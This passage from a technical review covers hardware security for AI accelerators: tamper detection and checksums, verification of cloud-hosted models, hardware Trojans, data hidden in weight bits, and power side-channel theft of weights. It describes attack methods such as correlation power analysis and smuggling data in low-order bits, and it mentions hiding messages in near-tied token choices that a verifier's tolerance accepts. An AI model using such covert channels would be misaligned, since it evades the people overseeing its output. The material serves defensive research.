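Suppose untampered results have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1%, and the checker raises an alarm when a result is off by more than 3%. Then 0.27% of checks on an untampered chip will trigger an alarm. A service that makes a million checks a day would get 2,700 false alarms, so it might raise the limit to 4.9%, which would reduce them to about one a day. The table shows how often each limit catches tampering that shifts the result by a fixed amount.

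| Shift | One run, limit 3% | One run, limit 4.9% | Average of 100 runs, limit 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.005% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 84% | 18% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the last column hold only if all the noise is fresh in each run, so that averaging 100 runs cuts it to 0.1%. But averaging does not reduce programming noise. If the 1% consists of 0.8% programming noise and 0.6% read noise, 100 runs reduce the total only to 0.8%. The limit then has to be 2.4%, and the checker catches a 1% shift only 4% of the time.

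An operator could avoid most of this problem by measuring each chip soon after programming it and comparing later results with that record. But drift would gradually make the record outdated, and the record would include the effects of any tampering that happened before the first measurement.

### Checksums for matrix products

A checksum can test a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose activations of 5 and 6 enter a layer with two neurons, one with weights 1 and 3 and the other with weights 2 and 4. The outputs are 23 and 34, which add up to 57. A third neuron whose weights are the sums of the other two neurons' weights, 3 and 7, should give the same total, and 5 × 3 + 6 × 7 is 57.

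If a fault turns the 34 into 38, the outputs add up to 61, which is 4 too high. A second checksum can locate the error by counting the first output once and the second output twice. Its weights are 5 and 11, so it gives 91, while the faulty outputs give 23 + 2 × 38 = 99, which is 8 too high. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the error is in the second output, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

A layer with 4,096 neurons needs only two extra neurons for the checksums. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports that checksums slowed matrix products on a Huawei chip by 12% on average, compared with over 200% for duplicating the computation. The operator has to calculate the checksum weights before an attacker can reach the model. If a bit flip has already changed a weight from 4 to 68, the checksum and the total it is compared with will both include the 68, so they will agree and the check will miss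 the change.

In exact integer arithmetic, any difference between the totals proves that something went wrong. In floating point, the two totals round differently, so the checker needs a threshold. The textbook threshold is proportional to the number of products times the format's relative rounding error, and the theory behind it requires this value to be at most 0.01. For 4,096 products, the value is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16 (Khosla 2026, *Calibrating the Checksum*), so the theory gives no usable threshold for bfloat16.

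Khosla measured the rounding differences instead, in 20,000 undisturbed matrix products on an Nvidia T4, and extrapolated a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million products. The next test flipped single bits in the outputs, 200 times for each group of bits:

| Bit flipped in a bfloat16 output | Flips caught |
|---|---|
| Upper exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
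| Upper fraction bits | 5% |
| Lower fraction bits | 0% |

The checksum also missed every case with two or four flips in the lower fraction bits. Random flips there rarely affect a network's results, but real faults can also cause small errors. Khosla cites a study in which a checksum found the errors on only one of 15 faulty production machines.

Gao and colleagues calculate a threshold from the largest, smallest and average values in each row. This threshold was 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, but 48 to 158 times in bfloat16. Much of the rounding error comes from the last step, when the chip rounds its 32-bit sums to 16 bits. Checking the sums before that step lets the test detect errors about 1,000 times smaller.

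Approximate multipliers cause a further difficulty, because multiplying an input by the sum of two weights can give a different result from adding the separate products. Mitchell's logarithmic multiplier correctly returns 10 for 5 × 2 and 20 for 5 × 4, but it returns 28 for 5 × 6. If two neurons have weights of 2 and 4, their checksum neuron has a weight of 6. For an input of 5, the two neurons' outputs add up to 30 while the checksum neuron returns 28, even without a fault. The threshold has to allow for such differences.

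Analog hardware would need an even looser threshold. Suppose a crossbar has 256 outputs, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 unit. The error in their sum has a standard deviation of √256 = 16 units, so a threshold of three standard deviations is 48 units, even if a digital circuit computes the checksum exactly. An attacker could shift one output by 30 units and usually go undetected. Checking the outputs in groups of 16 would lower the threshold to 12 units but would require 16 checksum neurons instead of one.

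Checksums like these are designed to catch accidental faults. An attacker who can change several outputs can add 100 to one and subtract 100 from another, which leaves the plain sum unchanged. Changes of +100, −200 and +100 to three neighbouring outputs also leave the second checksum unchanged. Multiplying the outputs by secret random numbers before adding them would make it very hard for an attacker to choose changes that cancel out.

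### Verifying a model on someone else's hardware

Customers of a cloud provider have a similar problem, because a provider that advertises an open model in 16-bit precision could save money by secretly running a 4-bit version. Cryptographic proofs could rule this out, but they are slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 986 seconds to prove one computation of a 13-billion-parameter model. Several recent methods instead rerun some of the provider's work and accept small differences in the results.

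In TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. TOPLOC uses large activations because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the activations. A record passes if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent and the fraction bits of the rest are close enough.

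Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing some of the same results, so it might make mistakes on new hardware. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit floating point was small, and slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. A valid record also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write the text with a small, cheap model, then run the large model over it to produce a valid record.

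Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness by checking how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers and should pick the same token unless two totals are nearly equal. The verifier computes

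margin = highest total − total of the token the provider returned.

If the totals are 12.31 for "river" and 12.29 for "stream", a provider's choice of "stream" has a margin of 0.02, which rounding could explain. A margin of 3 would be suspicious. The test averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

With a false alarm rate of 1%, this test detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache, which is a smaller change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second test, which compares compressed activations, detected 4-bit weights within two tokens, but it cannot check how the tokens were chosen. The first test requires a shared seed, and both require a trusted copy of the model and a set of honest runs for calibration.

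Which runs count as honest affects what the tests can detect. When Karvonen and colleagues first accepted results from two types of GPU for one Qwen model, the token test could not detect a provider that used a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 1.1 instead of the claimed 1.0. The test could detect this change when the provider and the verifier had the same hardware. A second software package differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so the researchers left it out of the honest set.

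A stricter test simulates an attacker who knows the limits and uses the full error they allow. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) checks every operation in a 32-bit network separately, with limits measured across four types of GPU and then tripled as a safety margin. The simulated attacker tried to produce a chosen wrong answer by changing results inside the network while keeping each operation within its limit. The paper also tests looser limits derived from the theory of rounding. The table gives the attacker's highest success rate in any group of targets.

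| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on GPUs | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, high probability | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The measured limits caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. For these two networks, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical ones. Results from honest GPUs typically differed by 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, whereas an analog matrix product can be off by several percent. Limits wide enough for an analog chip would probably give an attacker at least 1,000 times as much room as the measured limits, which is more than the theoretical limits that already failed.

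Even a very small tolerance can hide some faults completely. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) injected five kinds of rounding fault into the 8-bit layers of a small Qwen model, and a set of standard checks never detected four of them. Each fault moved an output by at most one bfloat16 step, and two correct GPU programs can also differ by that much.

Chen removes the differences that arise without tampering by making every scale factor a power of two. The integer sums in these layers are exact, so the programs differ only in how they apply the scale factors afterwards. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the order of the steps no longer matters. With this change, the two programs generated identical text for all eight test prompts in each of three models, and perplexity changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. A checker can then require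 exact equality. This works only for digital hardware, since no choice of scale factors removes analog noise.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. Chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms and outsource manufacturing, so many people have an opportunity to insert one. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that a Trojan can pass factory tests by staying inactive until a rare trigger occurs.

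In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski simulated Trojans in accelerators with approximate multipliers. They tested three small image networks on 12,630 greyscale pictures of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker could modify one processing element, a small circuit that does part of a layer's work. The Trojan became active when a certain value appeared in memory. The table shows the share of pictures misclassified when the Trojan was active in different layers.

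| Layer and effect of the Trojan | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | GhostNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Convolution: multiplier becomes less precise | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Pooling: returns the minimum, not the maximum | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| Activation: output leaves its range of 0 to 6 | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| Classification: picks the lowest score | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Trojan in the classification layer does severe damage but is easy to notice once active, so it needs a rare trigger to pass a test. The Trojan that lowers a multiplier's precision could pass an accuracy test even while active, and in GhostNet the error rate was slightly lower with it than without it. Sun and colleagues did not test the same networks with exact multipliers, so their results do not show that approximation makes Trojans more harmful.

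They propose two protections for the vulnerable layers. One triplicates the important processing elements and takes a majority vote, which increases the chip area by 6 to 10%; protecting every element this way would nearly double the area. An attacker who knows about this would move the Trojan to an unprotected pooling element, where it causes total error rates of 9 to 14%. The other method uses two spare elements to recheck the rest in turn, and replaces any whose results disagree with theirs. It adds 0.2 to 0.4% to the area and keeps error rates at 5 to 14%, but a full round of checks takes up to 148 clock cycles, during which the chip may give wrong answers.

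Both protections assume a single Trojan, and neither would detect a Trojan that only leaks data. Both also rely on identical circuits giving identical results, which is true of approximate digital circuits but not of analog ones.

### Why accuracy tests miss small changes

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. On a test of 10,000 questions, chance gives its score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. A test of that size could not reliably detect tampering that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. The test would need about 810,000 questions for that drop to be three times the standard error.

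Comparing individual answers with those of a reference copy is more sensitive. Even ten changed answers would stand out on exact hardware, but noisy hardware may change hundreds anyway, making the ten malicious ones hard to find. Neither method helps much against a rare trigger. If one input in a million activates a Trojan, a test with 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of including a triggering input.

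Analog noise alone can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, as it did with the original Phi-3-mini. If an attacker weakened a model's refusals by a similar amount, an operator might attribute the change to noise and not investigate.

### Data hidden in low-order bits

Changing the lowest bits of a network's weights barely affects how well it works, so someone can use those bits to store other data. To hide the bits 1, 0 and 1 in weights stored as 64, 37 and 22, a program changes the weights to 65, 36 and 23. One bit in each of a billion weights stores 125 megabytes.

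Hiding data in the last bit of each weight can have very little effect on accuracy. A program that starts from the unrounded weights can round each one to the nearest value with the required last bit, which causes the same rounding error as using 7-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones. In the VGG19 tests described earlier, exact 7-bit arithmetic was only 0.4 points less accurate than 8-bit. Models in 16-bit formats can hold more hidden data. If the lowest four bits of bfloat16 weights are as unimportant as the memory tests suggest, a model with 8 billion weights could hold up to 4 gigabytes.

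An employee could use this to smuggle customer records out of a company by hiding them in a model the company publishes. The hidden data cannot run by itself, and the model behaves normally. A hash offers no protection if the company calculates it after the employee has inserted the data. If the employee also encrypts the data, it looks random, much as the lowest bits of trained weights usually do.

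A tolerance also lets a compromised server hide messages in a model's output. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, the server can choose between them to send one bit, and the verifier will accept either. Karvonen and colleagues mention parallel work that uses their approach to detect such messages.

Watermarking is a benign use of the same spare bits. A model's owner writes an identifying code into weights chosen with a secret key, and can later check a suspected copy for it.

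Requantizing the weights to fewer bits removes both kinds of hidden content. If the new levels are multiples of 16, 64 and 65 both become 64, and the hidden bit is lost. A company can clean a model from an untrusted source this way, but a thief can also remove a watermark. For a watermark to survive, the owner has to change the weights by more than the rounding will erase, and larger changes are likely to reduce accuracy more.

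Random noise destroys large amounts of data more easily than a short watermark. If it flips each hidden bit with probability p, the share of the capacity that even the best error-correcting code can still use is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 10%, this leaves 66 of the 125 megabytes, and at p = 50% it leaves nothing. A billion weights can hold almost 4 million copies of a 256-bit watermark, and a majority vote among the copies would recover it even if noise flipped 49% of the bits.

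Writing a model to an analog chip adds enough noise to erase both the hidden data and the watermark. Programming noise of 2% of the largest weight is about 2.5 steps of an 8-bit weight, which makes the lowest bit unreadable no matter how many copies there are. They survive only in the digital file the operator used to program the chip.

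## Leakage of models through power use and stored weights

An attacker may want to copy a model rather than tamper with it, because training is expensive and a copy of the weights makes adversarial inputs and bit-flip attacks easier to prepare. An accelerator can leak its weights through its power use, which depends on the numbers it is processing, or through its memory, since some analog memories keep their weights when the power is off.

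### How power use reveals a weight

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as power use, that reveals information about its data. Digital circuits use energy mainly when bits switch. If a register (a small store for one number) starts at zero, writing 15 (1111 in binary) switches four bits, while writing 9 (1001) switches two. An attacker who knows the activation can therefore predict the power use for every possible weight and see which prediction fits the measured power. The table shows how many bits switch when a chip multiplies three activations by a secret weight and stores each product in an empty register.

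| Guessed weight | Activation 1 | Activation 3 | Activation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the measured power for three inputs is proportional to 2.2, 3.9 and 3.1, the best guess for the weight is 5. Correlation power analysis does this with thousands of inputs. The attacker records the power use during each run (a trace), calculates the correlation between predicted and measured power for every guess, and picks the guess with the highest correlation. Weights of 5 and 10 would switch the same number of bits, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Attackers therefore prefer to target later steps, where the running sum also depends on other weights.

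Noise hides these differences in a single trace, but averaging many traces reveals them. Suppose one extra switching bit adds 1 unit of power and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 units. Averaging 1,600 traces reduces the noise to 20/√1,600 = 0.5 units. If the signal is half as large, the attacker has to reduce the noise to 0.25 units, which takes 6,400 traces. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore quadruples the number of traces needed, provided that the noise is independent across traces. Engineers often define the ratio using variances instead, and halving that ratio only doubles the number of traces.

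Lee and colleagues describe attacks that measure power use without physical access to the device, either through a software monitoring interface or through a measuring circuit that the attacker places on a programmable chip shared with the victim.

### Parallel units hide each other

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of MAC units affects the attack. They used a programmable chip with 8-bit weights and slowed it to 1 MHz to get clean measurements. With a single unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to identify the first two weights from 65,536 possible pairs. With eight or more units in parallel, the attack failed even with 100,000 traces.

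More traces would probably not have helped, because the attack also failed above about 15 units in a noise-free simulation. All the units multiply the same activation at once, each by its own weight, so the power used by the other units also depends on the attacker's input. Averaging doesn't remove their contribution, and a wrong guess can match the total power better than the right one. In encryption hardware, the parallel parts usually process different data, so they act like independent noise on each other.

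Guessing eight 8-bit weights together would mean searching 2⁶⁴ combinations. Holding a small electromagnetic probe close to the chip is more practical, but Brosch and colleagues estimate that in their setup the probe would have to pick up signals from four MAC units or fewer. Google's TPU has tens of thousands of MAC units, so attacks based on total power mainly threaten small devices that do a few multiplications at a time.

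Preparation can make an attack on such a device much faster. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that first builds statistical templates of the power use of a floating-point multiplication, then recovers a 32-bit weight from a few hundred traces.

### Approximate circuits as a defence

Approximate hardware might hide weights because its errors disturb the relation between data and power. In *Security of Approximate Neural Networks against Power Side-channel Attacks*, Japa, Miskelly and colleagues (2025) attacked a processing element that they had approximated by running its clock so fast that not every result could settle, lowering its voltage, or simplifying its circuit.

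Recovering the weights took 48 measurements on the exact version and at least 200 on every approximate version. The lowest of these, 200, was for a simplified circuit at 25% approximation, while some versions took more than 1,024. Lowering the voltage gave the best combination of security, power and speed, followed by overclocking, with simplified circuits well behind both.

Japa and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio fell rapidly as they increased the approximation. If the noise was independent between measurements, the rise from 48 to 200 corresponds to a drop of about 6 decibels, which halves the amplitude ratio. A rise to 1,024 corresponds to a drop of about 13 decibels, which leaves roughly a fifth of the original amplitude ratio.

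This protection is weak against a patient attacker. At ten runs per second, 1,024 measurements take less than two minutes, and a million take 28 hours. The result of "more than 1,024" is only a lower bound, so some versions may be much harder to attack, but a 20-fold increase alone delays the attacker only a little.

A simplified circuit's errors are fixed, so an attacker who knows the design can predict the wrong products and correlate the measured power with them instead of with the exact products. Errors from overclocking or low voltage are harder to predict because they depend on small timing differences within the chip. This may partly explain why these two methods did better, although averaging still removes any random part of the errors.

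### A defence that skipped the wrong work

MACPruning, a defence that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, deliberately approximates the first layer of an image network by randomly skipping pixels that have little effect on the output. Each run then uses a given weight at a different moment, and the attacker doesn't know which products are in the running sum. In theory, the number of traces the attacker needs grows exponentially.

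Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, broke this defence on a small processor. The defence's code was not public, so they reimplemented it from the published description. The program takes a slightly different path for an important pixel, a less important pixel that it uses, and one that it skips. Each path leaves a pattern of a different length and shape in the power trace. They identified these patterns, cut out the sections for important pixels, joined them and ran an ordinary correlation attack on the result. They targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in the first layer and recovered 96% of the important ones.

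Casalino and colleagues argue that the underlying weakness is the rule for skipping, which never skips important pixels. The attacker can work from those pixels alone, and they are the ones a useful copy needs most. Rewriting the program so that every path looks the same would therefore not fix the problem. Approximate designs often protect important data from errors to preserve accuracy, so other defences based on approximation may well have the same weakness.

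### Weights that remain when the power is off

An attacker who can open a device may not need power measurements. Resistive, phase-change and flash memories keep their contents without power, possibly for years. Even ordinary DRAM keeps its data for a short time after losing power, and Lee and colleagues describe attacks in which somebody removes the memory and reads it on another machine.

Many digital devices also store their models in flash, but they can encrypt the file and decrypt each weight just before using it. A crossbar multiplies by the conductances of its cells, so in the simplest design the cells have to hold the weights in readable form. *PUFiM*, which proposes a protected design based on ferroelectric transistors, identifies this as the main cause of model leakage from in-memory chips. SRAM versions lose their weights at power-off, but Huang points out that they have to download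 the model again at each start, so the download needs protection instead.

Some protections may add fairly little overhead. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, simulated two protections that each added less than 10% to area, delay and power.

### What currents and converters reveal

The total current of a crossbar reveals little about individual weights. In a design with paired cells, a row with weights of 4, −1 and 2 draws a current proportional to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 if the lowest conductance is close to zero. A row with weights of 3, 3 and 1 draws the same current. An attacker who activates one row at a time and measures the total current learns one sum per row.

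The converters leak differently, because a common type of ADC finds each value by binary search and uses an amount of energy that depends on the digital result. If a few ADCs convert the columns one after another, the power trace contains information about individual column totals. *PowerGAN* (2023) uses simulated traces of the array and its converters to reconstruct the images a user gave the chip. An attacker who knows the inputs could in principle use the column totals to solve for the weights.

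Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, had a more modest goal. They simulated a resistive-memory accelerator and recovered the architecture of the network on it, without the weights. Their attacker knows how the hardware works, controls when each image enters the chip, and can measure the power of each tile, a crossbar with its converters, separately. The attack combines four observations:

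| Observation | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Which tiles start at the same time | Which tiles belong to the same layer |
| Number of matrix products per image | Whether the layer is convolutional (many) or fully connected (one) |
| Time spent on conversions | Number of columns in use, and so the number of outputs |
| Average power of the array | Number of rows in use, and so the filter size |

In one layer, for example, the conversion times showed that the weights filled the 128 columns of three tiles and 96 columns of a fourth. The design uses four columns for each output, so the layer has (3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs. The power measurement can be rough because few filter sizes are possible. With six input channels, a 5 × 5 filter takes 150 rows and a 6 × 6 filter takes 216. In this way, the attack correctly reconstructed LeNet from the traces of 23 tiles.

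At 10 billion samples per second, Wang and colleagues could count the columns in every layer with up to 2 milliwatts of noise, but at 3 milliwatts they failed in fully connected layers. At 500 million samples per second, 1 milliwatt was enough to stop them in those layers. Convolutional layers were easier because they repeat the same operation many times per image, so an attacker can average the repeated measurements. An attacker should be able to do the same for fully connected layers by sending the same image repeatedly. A designer can disguise the patterns in power use with random delays and unnecessary conversions, but these take time and energy.

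Many companies use published architectures, so the architecture alone is often worth less than the weights. Tests on real analog chips are also lacking. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) notes that one such simulated attack has not been confirmed on manufactured resistive-memory hardware.

### Measurements of a digital in-memory design

Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a real test in *Make it Darker*, though with a digital design. Their network has one-bit weights stored in SRAM, and a counter adds up the products one at a time. They built the counting circuit on a programmable chip and measured its power. They guessed the weights four bits at a time and recovered the correct ones after 4,500 traces.

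Their defence adds the products in random order and replaces the counter with one that changes exactly one bit at every step. An ordinary counter doesn't change when a product is 0, which is easy to see in a trace. The new one alternates between stepping up and down for zeros, so that the steps cancel, and corrects the total at the end if the number of zeros was odd. The attack on this version failed even with a million traces.

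The counter's average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 6.6 to −1.8 decibels, a factor of seven in variance. This drop alone would raise the number of traces needed about sevenfold, or about 50-fold by the stricter rule that Mir and colleagues use. Even a 50-fold increase would bring the total to only 225,000 traces, so the random order probably provides much of the protection. Unlike MACPruning, the random order affects every product and leaves none out.

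In a 40-nanometre design, the protected circuit uses 51% more power and 37% more area than the original. Masking, the conventional defence, splits secret values into random parts and would have used 683% more power. These figures apply to the small counting circuit, so the increase for a whole chip would be smaller.

### Tying a model to one chip

Differences between chips are usually a nuisance, but they can also be used for security. No two chips have exactly the same transistors, and a physical unclonable function is a circuit that turns these differences into a code. For example, it can compare two cells of the same design and return 1 if the first conducts better and 0 otherwise. Another chip of the same design will give a different code, and the manufacturer cannot choose which code a chip gives.

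A chip can use such a code to scramble its stored weights by flipping each bit whose matching code bit is 1, then reversing the flips during the computation. If a thief copies the stored bits to another chip, that chip's code will differ in about half the positions, so about half the recovered bits will be wrong. This method suits networks that tolerate errors, because a code bit that changes as the chip warms up or ages damages only one bit of one weight, whereas a single wrong key bit in ordinary encryption makes the whole file unreadable.

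*Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning models* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for resistive memory that is meant to protect the user's data as well as the model. *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* describes a chip built by Chen, Han and colleagues for a similar purpose. The chip combines an ordinary digital key with an analog key derived from differences between the transistors in its memory array, and it decrypts the weights while multiplying by them. In a test on heart signals, a cloned model's accuracy stayed below 40% even when the thief had the digital key and all the encrypted weights.

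A network can also learn to depend on one chip's peculiarities. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, made one layer of a network from the random variation of commercial flash cells. Nobody can reproduce this layer on another chip, so a thief who copies the other layers has an incomplete network. However, each chip presumably needs its own training.

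Huang simulated a simpler version that relies on errors in the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs). Each ADC has small fixed offsets from manufacturing, which lower the network's accuracy. To correct this, the manufacturer runs training images through the chip, calculates the gradients in software and adjusts the weights on the chip. One pass through the training data was usually enough, and each update changed less than 0.2% of the weights on average. The adjusted weights are fitted to that chip's offsets, so they work poorly on other chips.

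This lock is weaker when the offsets are smaller. With larger transistors and a better type of converter, the offsets barely reduced accuracy, so a copied model would work almost normally. A thief with suitable training images could also repeat the adjustment on the new chip. Huang estimates that one pass takes less than a minute of chip time, not counting the software's share of the work.

None of these locks prevents a thief from measuring what the chip does while it is unlocked. Researchers who attacked IBM's analog chip, for example, estimated its effective weights from its outputs. Weights recovered this way are ordinary numbers that would work on any computer. However, a thief needs access to the inputs and outputs of individual crossbars to recover them.

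### How exact a stolen copy has to be

A network that tolerates hardware errors also tolerates errors in a stolen copy of its weights, so a thief does not need to recover them exactly. Simulated programming noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's score by 8 points but lowered the score of the version trained for analog hardware by only 2.2, so hardware-aware training makes a slightly wrong copy more useful. The best 4-bit version lost 2.4 points, so a thief would need only about the top four bits of each weight, plus the scale factors.

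Correlation attacks recover some weights exactly and get others completely wrong, rather than making small errors in all of them. The result resembles the damage from failing memory cells. Networks trained with weight clipping coped well with that kind of damage, though most of the wrong bits were unimportant ones. An attacker can limit the damage by setting doubtful weights to zero, which usually does less harm than a large random value.

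An error in one recovered weight also makes the rest harder to recover, because it makes all the attacker's later predictions less accurate. Attacking a neuron's tenth weight requires predicting the running sum after the first nine, and attacking the second layer requires the outputs of the first. An approximate copy may therefore be accurate enough to use but too inaccurate to continue the attack.

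A thief who can query the device can improve an imperfect copy of its model by training the copy on the device's answers. This should take far fewer examples than training a network from scratch. It also weakens defences that leave a stolen model at low accuracy, since even a damaged copy may be a useful starting point.

Some attacks need exact weight values. An attacker planning a bit-flip attack, for example, has to know whether a particular stored bit is 0 or 1. A copy with only the upper bits of each weight is less useful for this, but it also lacks any watermark the owner put in the lower bits.

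Errors may protect the training data better than they protect the model. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a network's weights to reconstruct examples from its training data, such as faces. *Low-Power and Secure Implementation of Neural Networks by Approximation* describes a defence that runs DRAM at a voltage low enough to corrupt some of the weights. In simulations that allowed a 1.5% loss of accuracy, this reduced the similarity between reconstructed and real training data by 55% for shallow networks and 40% for deep ones. If the errors change from one reading to the next, an attacker who can read the memory many times could remove most of them by majority vote.
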